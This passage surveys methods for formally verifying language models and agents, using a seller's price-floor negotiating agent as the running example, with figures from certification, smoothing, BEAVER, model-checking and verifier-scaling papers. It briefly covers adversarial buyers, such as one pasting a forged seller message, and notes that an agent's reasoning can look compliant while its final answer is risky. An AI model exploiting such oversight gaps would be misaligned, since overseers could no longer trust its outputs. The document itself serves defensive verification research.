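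Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, bound how much a single edit can change a classifier's scores. If one edit can reduce the winning label's lead by at most 1, for example, then a lead of 2.5 is safe against two edits. Their certificate needs only one run of the network, and they report that it is about 10,000 times faster to compute than existing certificates.

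The method covers convolutional classifiers, not transformers. It certified the correct label for 38.80% of the news articles in AG-News at distance one and 13.93% at distance two. AG-News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that gave every article the same label would score 25% at any distance.

AdaptDel uses *randomised smoothing*, which works on much larger models because it only needs to run them. A base classifier reads many copies of the message, each with some tokens deleted at random, and the label that wins most often becomes the answer. The idea is easiest to see when each token has the same probability p of deletion and the edits are r substitutions. With probability pʳ, all r of the changed tokens disappear, and what remains of the two messages follows the same distribution. A label's share of the votes can therefore differ between the two messages by at most 1 − pʳ.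 If the label wins a share μ on the original, it keeps its majority as long as

μ − (1 − pʳ) > ½.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this holds for up to five substitutions, though the base classifier receives only a tenth of the message on average. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) starts from an earlier edit-distance certificate with separate bounds for insertions, deletions and substitutions, and develops approximate certificates that take less computation. Their guarantees are "marginal", which in statistics usually means that they hold on average over inputs rather than for each input.

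Casadio and colleagues note that researchers have tested smoothing on BERT and Alpaca, a chat model released in 2023. Other smoothing methods handle word substitutions directly, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports certificates for 76.45% of IMDB reviews. But these guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, not the model inside it. They are also probabilistic, because smoothing estimates the vote shares by sampling. Casadio and colleagues put the usual chance of a wrong certificate at 0.01%, which could mean about 100 errors in a million messages.

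Smoothing also can't guarantee the classifier's answer when the buyer rewrites the entire message. To tolerate 50 substitutions in a 50-token message, p⁵⁰, the probability that the base classifier sees an empty message, would have to exceed one half even with a unanimous vote. This limit comes from the property as well as the method, because a classifier whose answer stays the same whenever every token is replaced gives the same answer to every message of that length.

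### Where a finite vocabulary helps

Discreteness also helps a verifier in some ways. When it tries actual texts, every violation it finds comes from a text that a buyer could type, so it raises no false alarms.

It also gives branch and bound a place to stop. A verifier can start with a hull around all five versions of a word and, if the proof fails, split them into a group of two and a group of three. Each group has a smaller hull, and the hull of a single word is a point. In the example with f(x) = 1 − 4x(1 − x), separating the two tokens proves the property at once, whereas cutting the interval [0, 1] into smaller pieces leads to the false violation at 0.5. If every token has a list of candidates, this procedure must finish. In the worst case it lists all the texts, but it can stop early on any group whose hull is small enough for the proof to succeed. For one attention head, Ataei's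 exact method avoids that worst case.

The seller could make it possible to test every message by restricting what the buyer may send. Suppose a message contains only a quantity from 1 to 1,000, an offer of up to 1,000.00 in whole cents, and one of ten delivery terms. There are then a billion possible messages. A small network that processes a million a second could get through them all in 17 minutes, while a larger one that processes 100 a second would need about four months. If the agent has no randomness, the result would be as conclusive as a proof, apart from differences between machines.

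However, negotiations usually take more than one message. If the reply also depends on the buyer's previous offer, there are 10¹⁸ pairs of messages, and the faster network would need more than 30,000 years to process them all. The seller would then have to combine the list with bounds, or limit what the agent remembers.

### Why robustness to synonyms doesn't protect a price floor

Most of these certificates concern local robustness, which neither implies a price floor nor follows from one. An agent that replies "I'll take 50" to everything is robust to synonyms, but it breaks a floor of 100 every time. Another agent might change its wording or price whenever the buyer swaps in a synonym, yet never go below 100.

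In a negotiation, deleting one character can turn an offer of 100 into an offer of 10, and swapping two can turn 310 into 130. Casadio and colleagues treat such deletions and swaps as harmless noise, which makes sense for a misspelt "robot" but not for a price. An agent robust to these changes would give a buyer who offers 10 the same answer as one who offers 100. A list of substitutions for negotiation would at least have to leave numbers unchanged.

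A local certificate can still imply the floor for the texts it covers if the agent provably gives the same acceptable reply to all of them, but it is difficult to cover enough texts. If each certificate covers five versions of every token in a 50-token message, it applies to about 9 × 10³⁴ texts. The seller would need at least 10²¹⁵ such certificates to cover all 10²⁵⁰ possible messages.

Of the three descriptions, only the continuous region could cover every message a buyer might write. The verifier would define a region containing the embeddings of the entire vocabulary and let every position in the message vary over it. A proof would then hold for all 10²⁵⁰ messages. But the region would also contain vast numbers of points that aren't words, any of which could cause a false alarm. Its wide ranges would also loosen the bounds on attention's products. Each embedding in GPT-2 small has 768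 numbers, so a 50-token message would have an effective input dimension of 38,400, compared with 256 for the one-word queries of Shi and colleagues.

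## What has been proved about real language models?

The certified text classifiers have at most six layers. Researchers have also published narrower guarantees for text-generating models, from GPT-2 up to a model with 70 billion parameters. The seller would need to know what a guarantee holds fixed before relying on it.

| Type of guarantee | What may vary | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about part of a model | Vectors inside a small region | How one attention head or one layer behaves |
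| Bounds on output probabilities | Only the reply, for one fixed prompt | How likely the reply is to have some property |
| Statistical guarantee | Prompts, or random edits to a prompt | A rate or a majority vote, with a small chance of error |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Nothing | That a particular model produced a particular output |

### Which token a head attends to

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by working out what its parts compute. In GPT-2 small, for example, researchers found two first-layer heads that attend to the earlier copy of a repeated name. Such findings come from running the model on example texts, and they might not hold if the input changes slightly. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to certify that such findings hold throughout a region of inputs.

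They mainly check whether the token with the largest attention weight stays the same throughout the region. They also check whether chosen tokens keep at least a set share of the attention, such as 20%, and bound the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly the head spreads its attention. The closest earlier work they cite, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), used hand-written descriptions of the mechanism in a small transformer that picks the largest of several numbers.

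Zhang and colleagues enclose the activations in *constrained polynomial zonotopes*. Unlike ordinary zonotopes, these allow products of the weights, and the constraints are equations that the weights must satisfy. The product of a query and a key can then be written exactly as a quadratic formula, whereas McCormick planes would only bound the product.

Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the verifier can find the largest attention weight by comparing scores, without bounding any exponentials. Suppose a rival token's score minus the leading token's score is

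−0.5 + 0.2a − 0.1b + 0.1ab,

with a and b between −1 and 1. The varying terms add at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the difference never exceeds −0.1 and the rival never takes the lead. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before it computes the scores, which adds an error term to this formula.

In the GPT-2 small experiments, each text has eight tokens, and every coordinate of every embedding may move by up to ε. The effective input dimension is therefore 6,144, compared with 256 in the one-word queries of Shi and colleagues. The table gives the share of queries for which each method certified that the most attended token stays the same. The attack column gives the share for which a search found no perturbation that changes this token, which is an upper limit on the share any sound method can certify.

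| Model and layer | ε | Attack found no change | Zhang and colleagues | Interval arithmetic | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.005 | 24.6% | 9.6% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 78.1% | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer | 0.001 | 62.5% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
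| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 90.9% | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.001 | 83.1% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Interval arithmetic beats CROWN here because this version combines the query and key matrices first, which lets terms from a head's 64 products cancel, while the CROWN baseline bounds each product separately. The samples are small, with five texts for the first two layers of GPT-2 small, three for GPT-2 medium and one for the third layer. GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, took about 45 minutes per text.

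The certificates can distinguish between heads that earlier work put in the same category. On 60 prompts containing a repeated name, one of the two heads mentioned above behaved as expected in all 60 and the other in 36. At a radius of 0.0005, the method certified the first head's behaviour on every prompt and the second head's on only one. A failed certificate doesn't prove that the attention changes, but such a large difference is worth investigating.

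Some of the other reported numbers contradict each other. For the query about attention shares, at a radius of 0.005 in the first layer, the method certified 85.4% of 480 cases, but the property survived the attack in only 44.8%. At least 195 cases would then have both a certificate and a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength, explaining that the attack finds perturbations that random sampling misses. But if the attack broke a property within the region, any certificate for that property is false. The certified entropy ranges were also narrower on average than the ranges observed under attack, which is impossible if the certificates are sound. Unless the columns measure different things, these two sets of certificates are unsound. The results on the most attended token in GPT-2 don't have this problem.

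### An error estimated from samples

To reach the second layer, the verifier has to describe everything the first layer can output. Enclosing each layer's possible outputs in turn certified nothing on GPT-2's second layer. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation at the original input and add an allowance for its error.

The allowance must be at least as large as the worst error anywhere in the region. Finding that worst error is too hard, so the researchers measure how much the network's slopes change at 30 sampled points, take the largest change and multiply it by a safety factor. The true maximum could lie at a point they didn't sample. In tests on GPT-2's final output, an attack broke two certificates computed with a factor of 1.5, and the researchers raised the factor to 2.

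They argue that the method is sound because the sampled estimate of the error is always smaller than a proved bound. But the certificates use the estimate instead of the bound, and the estimate can be below the bound and still be smaller than the true error. The certificates beyond the first layer are therefore strong tests rather than proofs. On a synthetic model with vectors of eight numbers, after three layers and at a radius of 0.005, the estimate was 0.061 and the proved bound was about 125. An entry in a normalised vector of that length can't exceed 2.65 before rescaling, so the proved bound is useless at that depth.

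The same applies to their result for the whole of GPT-2 small, which concerns whether the most probable next token stays the same over the region. The method uses the linear approximation to compare that token with the 19 next most probable. For the other 50,237 tokens, it uses 20 sampled perturbations to estimate how far the model's final vector can move, then doubles the estimate. On 50 texts, it certified 98% at a radius of 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002, in about 22 seconds each. The attack found no change in the most probable token for 100%, 96% and 90% of the texts at those radii.

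The seller would learn little even from a sound version. The two larger radii are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region contains no text except the original, and running GPT-2 once already gives its next token for that text.

For BERT-tiny, a small classifier with two layers, Zhang and colleagues also built regions around five paraphrases of a sentence. These regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as the small boxes. In the first layer, the method certified which token received the most attention in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other. It is therefore possible to certify larger regions that contain real sentences for a single attention layer of a small model.

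### Layers and their interpretable stand-ins

Ladner and Althoff study the feed-forward blocks and the vectors passed between layers, which are harder to interpret than attention. A single unit in a feed-forward block often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train an *interpretable replacement network* with many more units, only a few of which are active at a time, and label each unit with a description such as "mold growth". The replacement network can be a *sparse autoencoder*, which reproduces the vectors passed between layers, or a *transcoder*, which reproduces the output of a feed-forward block.

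An interpretation based on such labels is reliable only if the replacement behaves like the original. For a transcoder, the property to prove is

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for all h in a set H,

where MLP is the model's own feed-forward block and TC is the transcoder. For an autoencoder A, the difference is h − A(h). The verifier searches for the smallest δ it can prove, and an attack looks for the largest difference it can find. The true worst case lies between the two.

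The usual way to obtain H would be to carry the set of all paraphrases of a sentence through the earlier layers. Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, and that the resulting sets often become too loose to be useful. Instead, they run the model on a collection of paraphrases, record the vector for one target word at the layer in question, and use the smallest box containing those vectors as H. The bound holds for every point in the box, but a paraphrase they didn't try could produce a vector outside it, where the bound doesn't apply. SafeNLP's boxes can also miss untried paraphrases.

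For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, they proved a δ below 1 for a typical sentence. Later layers were worse. The attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds aren't the only reason. For the layer-6 autoencoder, they also tried boxes with the same radius in every coordinate, and the median δ grew rapidly:

| Radius of the box | Median proved δ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 68 |
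| 0.1 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 |

Real paraphrases moved the vector at this layer by a median of 0.69 in the coordinate that moved most. On the paraphrase boxes, training the autoencoder to take the verifier's bounds into account cut the proved δ by about 90%, to a median of about 50.

Ladner and Althoff also report bounds for autoencoders attached to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a distilled Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. For layer 1 of Llama, when one word was replaced with a synonym, the attack found a median difference of 0.055 and the verifier proved a bound of 0.225. When another model rewrote the whole sentence, these figures rose to 0.187 and 1.935. This autoencoder has 131,072 units, so the verifier can handle very wide networks.

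However, the formula h − A(h) involves only the autoencoder, so these bounds don't cover Llama's own weights. Llama was used only to produce the sampled vectors. The bounds on GPT-2's transcoders do cover part of a language model, because MLP(h) is one of GPT-2's own feed-forward blocks, each of which has about 4.7 million weights.

In the paper's opening example, a safety reviewer sees features about biology for a sentence about culturing a sample. Changing "someone" to "somebody" appears to replace these with unrelated features, but the unrelated features come from the worst point that a search could find inside the box, not from the reworded sentence. There may be no sentence that produces that point, just as there may be none for the points between two synonyms that cause false alarms.

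Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most probable next token in 21% of the paraphrases. This matters when choosing which property to verify, because GPT-2 is often not locally robust to synonyms, and no verifier could prove that it is in those cases.

The same work also describes how proofs about single blocks could be combined into a proof about the whole model. Each block has an input box, and the proof for each block must show that all its outputs lie inside the next block's box. If the first box contains all the paraphrases, the combined proof covers them through every layer, even though the later boxes came from samples. The boxes are still too small for this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, they would need to be about five times as large, which would loosen the bounds again.

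### Every likely reply to one prompt

A seller might instead fix the buyer's message and study the agent's possible replies. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can produce many replies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the reply has a given property.

The method needs only the model's next-token probabilities, so it doesn't have to bound attention or any other operation inside the model. It builds a tree of possible replies, where each branch adds a token and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path. At each step, the method runs the model on the most probable unfinished text to get all possible next tokens. When a reply is complete, a program checks whether it has the property.

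Suppose a buyer offers 95, the price floor is 100, and the agent replies with a price. On the first run, the model gives "105" a probability of 0.6, "102" 0.25, "98" 0.1 and everything else 0.05. Later runs give the probability that the reply ends after each price.

| Model run on | Complete reply found | Probability that the reply respects the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | none | 0 to 1 |
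| Prompt + "105" | "105", probability 0.54 | 0.54 to 1 |
| Prompt + "102" | "102", probability 0.20 | 0.74 to 1 |
| Prompt + "98" | "98", probability 0.09 | 0.74 to 0.91 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the acceptable replies found so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the unacceptable ones. The gap of 0.17 is the probability of the replies still unresolved, such as those that begin with "105" and then continue. The bounds are valid after every step, so the seller can stop at any time.

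Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among methods of this kind, taking the most probable text first needs the fewest runs of the model to leave no unfinished text with a probability above some tolerance. Any such method has to run the model on every unfinished text above that tolerance, and theirs runs it on no others.

They tested five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. They called a prompt "risky" if the probability of an acceptable reply was provably below 90%, and "safe" if it was provably at least 90%. The table gives the results for toxicity on 300 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies.

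| Model | Average bounds on a non-toxic reply | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68% to 91% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% to 32% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4% to 39% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57% to 79% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% to 24% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The gaps are 21 to 39 percentage points. They are no wider for the largest model than for the smallest, because the difficulty depends on how many replies are likely, not on the number of parameters. A prompt took about two minutes.

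Part of the gap arises because the method saves memory by keeping only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a total probability of 99%, and counting the rest as unresolved. The bounds remain sound, but if the method discards 1% at each of 32 steps, 27% of the probability is unresolved at the end.

In the paper's comparison, BEAVER classified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a sampling method did with the same budget, but the sampling method was a weak baseline. Both methods had to give certain bounds, so the sampling method added up the probabilities of the distinct replies it drew. Ordinary statistics would do much better, though they would leave a little doubt that BEAVER removes. The same budget allows about 78 full-length replies, and if half of them were toxic, the true rate would almost certainly be above 10%.

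### What these bounds mean for a price floor

If a program checked the model's replies, the seller wouldn't have to translate the price floor into a condition on the model's internal numbers, a problem that verifiers of the network itself leave open. The program reads the finished text, so it can extract the price from "I could go down to 98" and compare it with the floor of 100. The seller would still need a program that does this reliably.

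A guarantee that replies never break the floor would almost certainly be false for an agent that samples from its full range of tokens. Apart from rounding, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every short text is a possible reply, including "50". At best, a proof could show that replies that break the floor are very unlikely. A prompt that Wadhwa and colleagues call safe could still produce an unacceptable reply almost 10% of the time.

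An agent that always picks the most probable token doesn't have this problem, because it has only one reply to each prompt. Running it once shows whether that reply respects the floor. The hard part is covering all the other prompts, which BEAVER doesn't attempt.

Long replies are also difficult. Suppose a model always has two equally likely choices for the next token. A nine-token text then has a probability of about 0.002, and a ten-token text slightly less than 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, the tightest Wadhwa and colleagues used in their main tests, the method would run the model 1,023 times and stop at ten tokens. If every reply were longer than that, it would find no complete reply and the bounds would still be 0 and 1. Real text is more predictable, but Wadhwa and colleagues capped replies at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other two tasks.

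Models that reason before they answer make the tree much deeper. For two such models, the experiments sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed. In the code task, some of the reasoning contained a draft that passed the security rules, but the answer was still provably risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. A seller who read only the agent's reasoning could therefore miss violations in its final answer.

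### Cutting the tree short

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a similar tree but treat each partial text as a state of a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Their tool, LLMChecker, passes the chain to an existing model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for such systems.

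PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic, is a language for stating properties of these chains. It can express that something eventually happens or that it always holds. For the seller, the property might be

P≥0.99 (G price ≥ 100),

which means that, with a probability of at least 99%, the text never contains a price below 100 at any step. The letter G stands for "always". The seller would supply a function that turns each partial text into a whole number, such as the lowest price mentioned so far.

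To keep the chain small, the tool follows only the most probable next tokens. It adds them until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has k of them. The remaining probability goes to a final state that represents all the texts left out. Gross and colleagues found that the probabilities of Gemma's top three tokens add up to 90% on average, so they suggest α = 0.9 and k = 3 for that model.

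That final state can hold most of the probability. If the tool keeps exactly 90% at each step, the explicit texts account for only 35% after ten tokens. With three choices per step, the tree has 59,049 texts at ten tokens and would have about 3.5 billion at 20.

The tool's results are exact for the shortened process, not for the language model. If the tool finds no text below the floor, the shortened process has zero probability of a violation, but in the ten-token example the language model's probability could be as high as 65%. The seller can get a valid upper bound on the language model's probability by adding the probability of the final state to that of the violations. BEAVER includes this correction in its bounds.

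### Guarantees from sampling

A bound proved for one prompt doesn't apply to others, but bounds for a random sample of prompts can support a statistical estimate for a whole collection. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a collection that pairs requests with adversarial instructions. They counted how many were provably risky and used the count to calculate a confidence interval for the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts about email addresses were risky for each of the five models. The result for each sampled prompt is certain, so the 5% chance of error comes only from generalizing to the whole collection.

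The method assumes that future prompts come from the same collection in the same proportions. With at most 50 requests per task and at most 200 sets of instructions for each, the collection had no more than 10,000 prompts. At the reported speed of 300 in under 25 minutes, Wadhwa and colleagues could have checked them all in about 14 hours, without statistics. A seller couldn't check every message a buyer might write.

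Suppose the seller tests 300 typical negotiations and the agent never goes below the floor. The seller can then be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million negotiations without a failure. Both figures apply only to buyers like those in the test. They don't cover a buyer who searches for a message that breaks the agent, because once they find one, they can send it every time.

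Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of a message, avoids that assumption for small changes. Its guarantee covers every message within a certain number of edits of the original, including any that an adversary picks. The guarantee can fail only through error in estimating the vote.

That chance can be made small without losing much. If all n copies produce the same answer, the true share of votes for it is at least e^(1/n), where e is the acceptable chance of error. For an error of 0.01%, this gives 91.2% with 100 copies and 99.1% with 1,000. In the scheme used to explain AdaptDel, which deletes each token with 90% probability, a share of 91.2% covers five substitutions and 99.1% covers six. More sampling wouldn't help, because even a true share of 100% would cover only six.

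The seller would have to deploy the voting system itself, which would need up to 1,000 runs for each answer. The buyer's offer would be missing from about nine in ten copies. Smoothing is a poor way to choose a price, though it might suit a filter that decides whether a message is abusive.

Wadhwa and colleagues list other statistical certificates closer to an agent's work, including some for risks in multi-turn conversations and for an agent's choice of tools. These also rely on sampling or smoothing, so the seller would need to ask how the researchers drew their samples.

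### Proof of which model ran

Cryptographers use the word "proof" in a different sense. Systems such as zkGPT let a model's owner prove that the model produced a particular output. The owner first publishes a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights, then runs the model and creates a short proof that those weights give that output for that input. Anybody can check the proof without seeing the weights.

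Such a proof covers a single run. If the agent accepts 60 when the floor is 100, the owner can still produce a valid proof that the model accepted 60. The proof does not show what the model would do with any other message.

A cryptographic proof could still be useful alongside a verified price floor. A certificate applies to one exact set of weights, and a client who relies on it can't normally see which weights the server is running. The proof would let the client check that each reply came from the certified model.

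## How wide is the gap to the agents that negotiate?

Language models have already bought and sold real goods for people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a second-hand market that the company set up for its employees in Slack, a workplace messaging program. The employees' agents took turns in random order, and each could list an item, bid on someone else's or close a deal. Nobody intervened once trading began, and the agents didn't ask their owners to approve a price.

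VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports 69 employees and more than 500 items. The 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees later exchanged the goods. If an agent had sold below its owner's minimum price, the owner would have found out only after the deal closed.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one determined who received which goods. *Anthropic's AI‑Powered Marketplace* (AI Insight Log) names two of the company's models, Claude Opus and the less capable Claude Haiku. Opus got about $4 more per item, and the participants often didn't notice the difference. Sellers therefore have a reason to choose the more capable model, which is probably also larger and therefore harder to verify. Anthropic doesn't disclose either model's parameter count.

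Project Deal was an experiment, as is Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for testing agents that buy and sell. But Pactum sells companies agents that negotiate with their suppliers. Meta's CICERO, an earlier negotiating agent, played the board game Diplomacy against people in 2022. It combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a separate planning program that chose its moves. Even that language model had about 36,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers in VNN-COMP.

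### A yardstick with a trillion parameters

Anthropic doesn't disclose the sizes of its models, so this comparison uses an open model. The French company Mistral put the weights of its largest model online on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token (Mistral, 2026). Gerke's *Large 4* had given about 49 billion active parameters for the preview version. The comparison covers only size and doesn't assume that anyone uses this model to negotiate.

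| Compared with | Parameters | Mistral Large 4, all parameters | Mistral Large 4, active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT in VNN-COMP | 76,000 | 14 million times as many | 680,000 times |
| Six-layer text classifier of Liu and colleagues | 9.4 million, without embeddings | 110,000 times | 5,500 times |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 8,500 times | 420 times |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 7,600 times | 380 times |

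These ratios are a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since α,β-CROWN did better on VGGNet16 than on the far smaller ViT networks. The other scales affect that difficulty more.

| Scale | ViT in VNN-COMP | Text classifier of Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 or 3 | 6 | 12 | not listed by Mistral |
| Longest input | 16 patches | a short review | 1,024 tokens | 1 million tokens |
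| Input numbers varied in published queries | 3,072 | 512 | 6,144 | – |
| Output of one run | one of 10 classes | one of 2 labels | one token | one token |
| Runs for a 100-token reply | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| Turns and tool calls | none | none | none in the published queries | as many as fit in the context |

The 6,144 entry for GPT-2 comes from Zhang and colleagues' queries about attention in eight-token texts, not from a proof about the whole model.

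### From one reply to a negotiation

A classifier gives its answer in a single run, but an agent that writes ten replies of 100 tokens each runs 1,000 times. Every run depends on the text before it, which includes the buyer's messages, the agent's own replies and the results of any tools it calls, such as a search of the seller's stock. The set X in the verification query has to include whatever those tools might return.

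A market with many agents makes X even larger. Suppose an agent reads 500 listings of 50 tokens each, all written by other agents. At GPT-2's width of 768, those 25,000 tokens would give the query 19.2 million varying inputs, more than 6,000 times as many as in the ViT benchmark.

Checking every possible conversation turn by turn is infeasible if the buyer may write anything, because with a vocabulary of 100,000, ten messages of 50 tokens have 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. The seller could instead try to prove that if none of the agent's earlier replies went below the floor, the next one won't either. This assumption is safe because the same proof covers each earlier reply in turn, starting with the first. The Cersyve benchmark's property about staying in a safe set has the same form.

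Such a proof would hold for negotiations of any length that fits in the context. But the agent would have to respect the floor after every possible history without an earlier violation, including one in which the buyer pastes in a forged message from the seller agreeing to 60. A context of a million tokens allows up to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ histories.

Running the model is cheap by comparison. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million written, so a negotiation that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 costs less than half a cent. The three million trial negotiations needed to show a violation rate below one in a million would cost about $14,000, though the result wouldn't cover a hostile buyer.

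### How much memory the coefficients need

Linear bound propagation bounds each number using one coefficient for every input that may vary. These coefficients can take up far more memory than the network's weights.

Consider GPT-2 small reading its maximum of 1,024 tokens. Each layer passes on 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 numbers. If every position in the text may vary, there are also 786,432 varying inputs, so one dense matrix of coefficients has

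(1,024 × 768)² ≈ 6.2 × 10¹¹ entries.

At four bytes each, that comes to about 2.5 terabytes. If only one token varies, the matrix has 768 columns and takes 2.4 gigabytes.

| What varies | Varying inputs | One dense matrix |
|---|---|---|
| One token in a text of 1,024 | 768 | 2.4 GB |
| A whole text of 50 tokens | 38,400 | 5.9 GB |
| A whole text of 1,024 tokens | 786,432 | 2.5 TB |
| A whole text of 1 million tokens, at GPT-2's width | 768 million | 2.4 million TB |

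These figures are calculated, not measured on a verifier. A real program would need separate matrices for the lower and upper bounds, but it could leave out nearly half of the entries, because a token in GPT-2 can't depend on later tokens, which makes the corresponding coefficients zero.

The verifier can also process the matrix in batches. If it bounds 1,000 of the 786,432 numbers at a time, each batch takes about 3.1 gigabytes, which fits easily on one graphics card. But the 787 batches together require as much multiplication as the full matrix.

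In CROWN's backward method, bounding one number takes about as much work as running the network up to that point. GPT-2 small has 3,072 GELUs per token in each of its 12 layers, or 37.7 million for the full text, and each needs a lower and an upper bound on its input. Each bound goes back through half the network on average, so bounding the GELUs alone takes roughly as much work as 38 million runs of the network. At 100 runs a second, that is a little over four days. Bounding the attention scores, which are twice as numerous, would add to that. A company could do this for an important query, but the bounds might be useless.

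### Splitting the verifier between two cards

Developers train large models by splitting them across many graphics cards, and a verifier can split a network the same way. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted two of these training methods to the verifier α,β-CROWN and tested them on two cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

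*Tensor parallelism* divides both the weights and the matrices of coefficients, and each card does its share of the multiplication. *Fully sharded data parallelism* divides only the stored weights, so each card still holds all the coefficients. Each card stores half of every weight matrix, and the two cards assemble the full matrix just before a layer needs it and discard it afterwards.

The largest network tested had 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs and about 1.07 billion weights, nearly nine times as many as GPT-2 small. Tensor parallelism reduced the peak memory on each card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But the network had no attention and hardly any depth, and the reported results cover memory use but not whether the bounds proved anything.

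In deeper networks, tensor parallelism saved memory but loosened the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate bounds to avoid extra communication between the cards. On a two-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the final bounds matched those from a single card to within 0.0000001. The lower bounds differed by up to 5.64 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. They remained sound because they only moved down, but after a drop of 792 the proof still holds only if the original margin was larger than that.

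The fully sharded version gave exactly the same bounds as a single card because it performed the same arithmetic. It reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. It reduced memory use before the calculation began by 80% to 90%, which is suspiciously large because splitting weights between two cards can save at most half of the space they occupy.

Most of that saving can't have come from dividing the weights. The widest network in this test had four layers of 8,192 units, so its weights took about 1.1 gigabytes at most. Yet the single-card version was using 8.8 gigabytes before it computed any bounds. The paper attributes the difference to extra buffers that the sharded version avoids. Its formula, which counts only weights and coefficients, predicts a peak saving of 12% to 21% for four-layer networks. Better memory management on one card might therefore achieve much of the measured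 saving.

Neither method helps much once the verifier starts to branch. α-CROWN then stores a slope for every undecided ReLU, separately for each property and each subproblem in the batch. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so sharding the weights saved no measurable memory. Communication between the cards added 4 megabytes. The apparent 27-fold advantage for sharding in early runs arose because the two versions were processing different amounts of work.

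The paper also reports a run on one of the vision transformers from VNN-COMP. The model's weights take up 0.3 megabytes, but the verifier's peak memory was 1,020 megabytes on each card, about 3,400 times as much. The bounds matched those from a single card. The run shows that the software can handle attention, but the paper doesn't report a proof of the property. The verifier did complete a proof for a convolutional network with 95 megabytes of weights, using slightly more memory per card than without sharding.

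Transformers would need even more of this storage, because the methods from Huang and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues also tune the planes for products. GPT-2 small computes about 76 million attention scores when it reads 1,024 tokens, and each score is a sum of 64 products. If every product had one share to tune for its lower plane and another for its upper plane, the shares would take 39 gigabytes for one final bound and one subproblem. The experiment on the digit classifier processed up to 4,096 subproblems at a time.

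### Memory can be bought, tighter bounds mostly can't

Companies with enough money can buy the memory they need. The 2.5-terabyte matrix would fit on 52 cards like those Vorobyov and Ilyushin used, and Gerke reports that Mistral trained its model on 3,800 newer processors. Batching makes the 52 cards unnecessary but takes longer.

Loose bounds are a problem even when memory is sufficient, as the experiments on GPT-2 show. For Zhang and colleagues' texts of eight tokens, a dense matrix of coefficients takes only about 150 megabytes, so more memory would not have tightened the bounds. The CROWN baseline still certified almost none of the queries about the second layer, although an attack found no counterexample to most of them.

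More hardware can tighten bounds indirectly by letting the verifier split a query into more cases, but the gain is small. A thousand times as many cards allow about ten more two-way splits along each branch in the same time, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten splits can halve the ranges of ten inputs, out of 6,144 in the eight-token queries or 786,432 in a full text. Each split helps more when a few neurons cause most of the uncertainty, as in the aircraft networks, but transformers lose precision across many operations.

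Hardware is more useful when a tight but slow method already exists. Ataei's conic method certifies each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately, so 144 machines could cut the time for a 13-token text from 15 hours to well under an hour.

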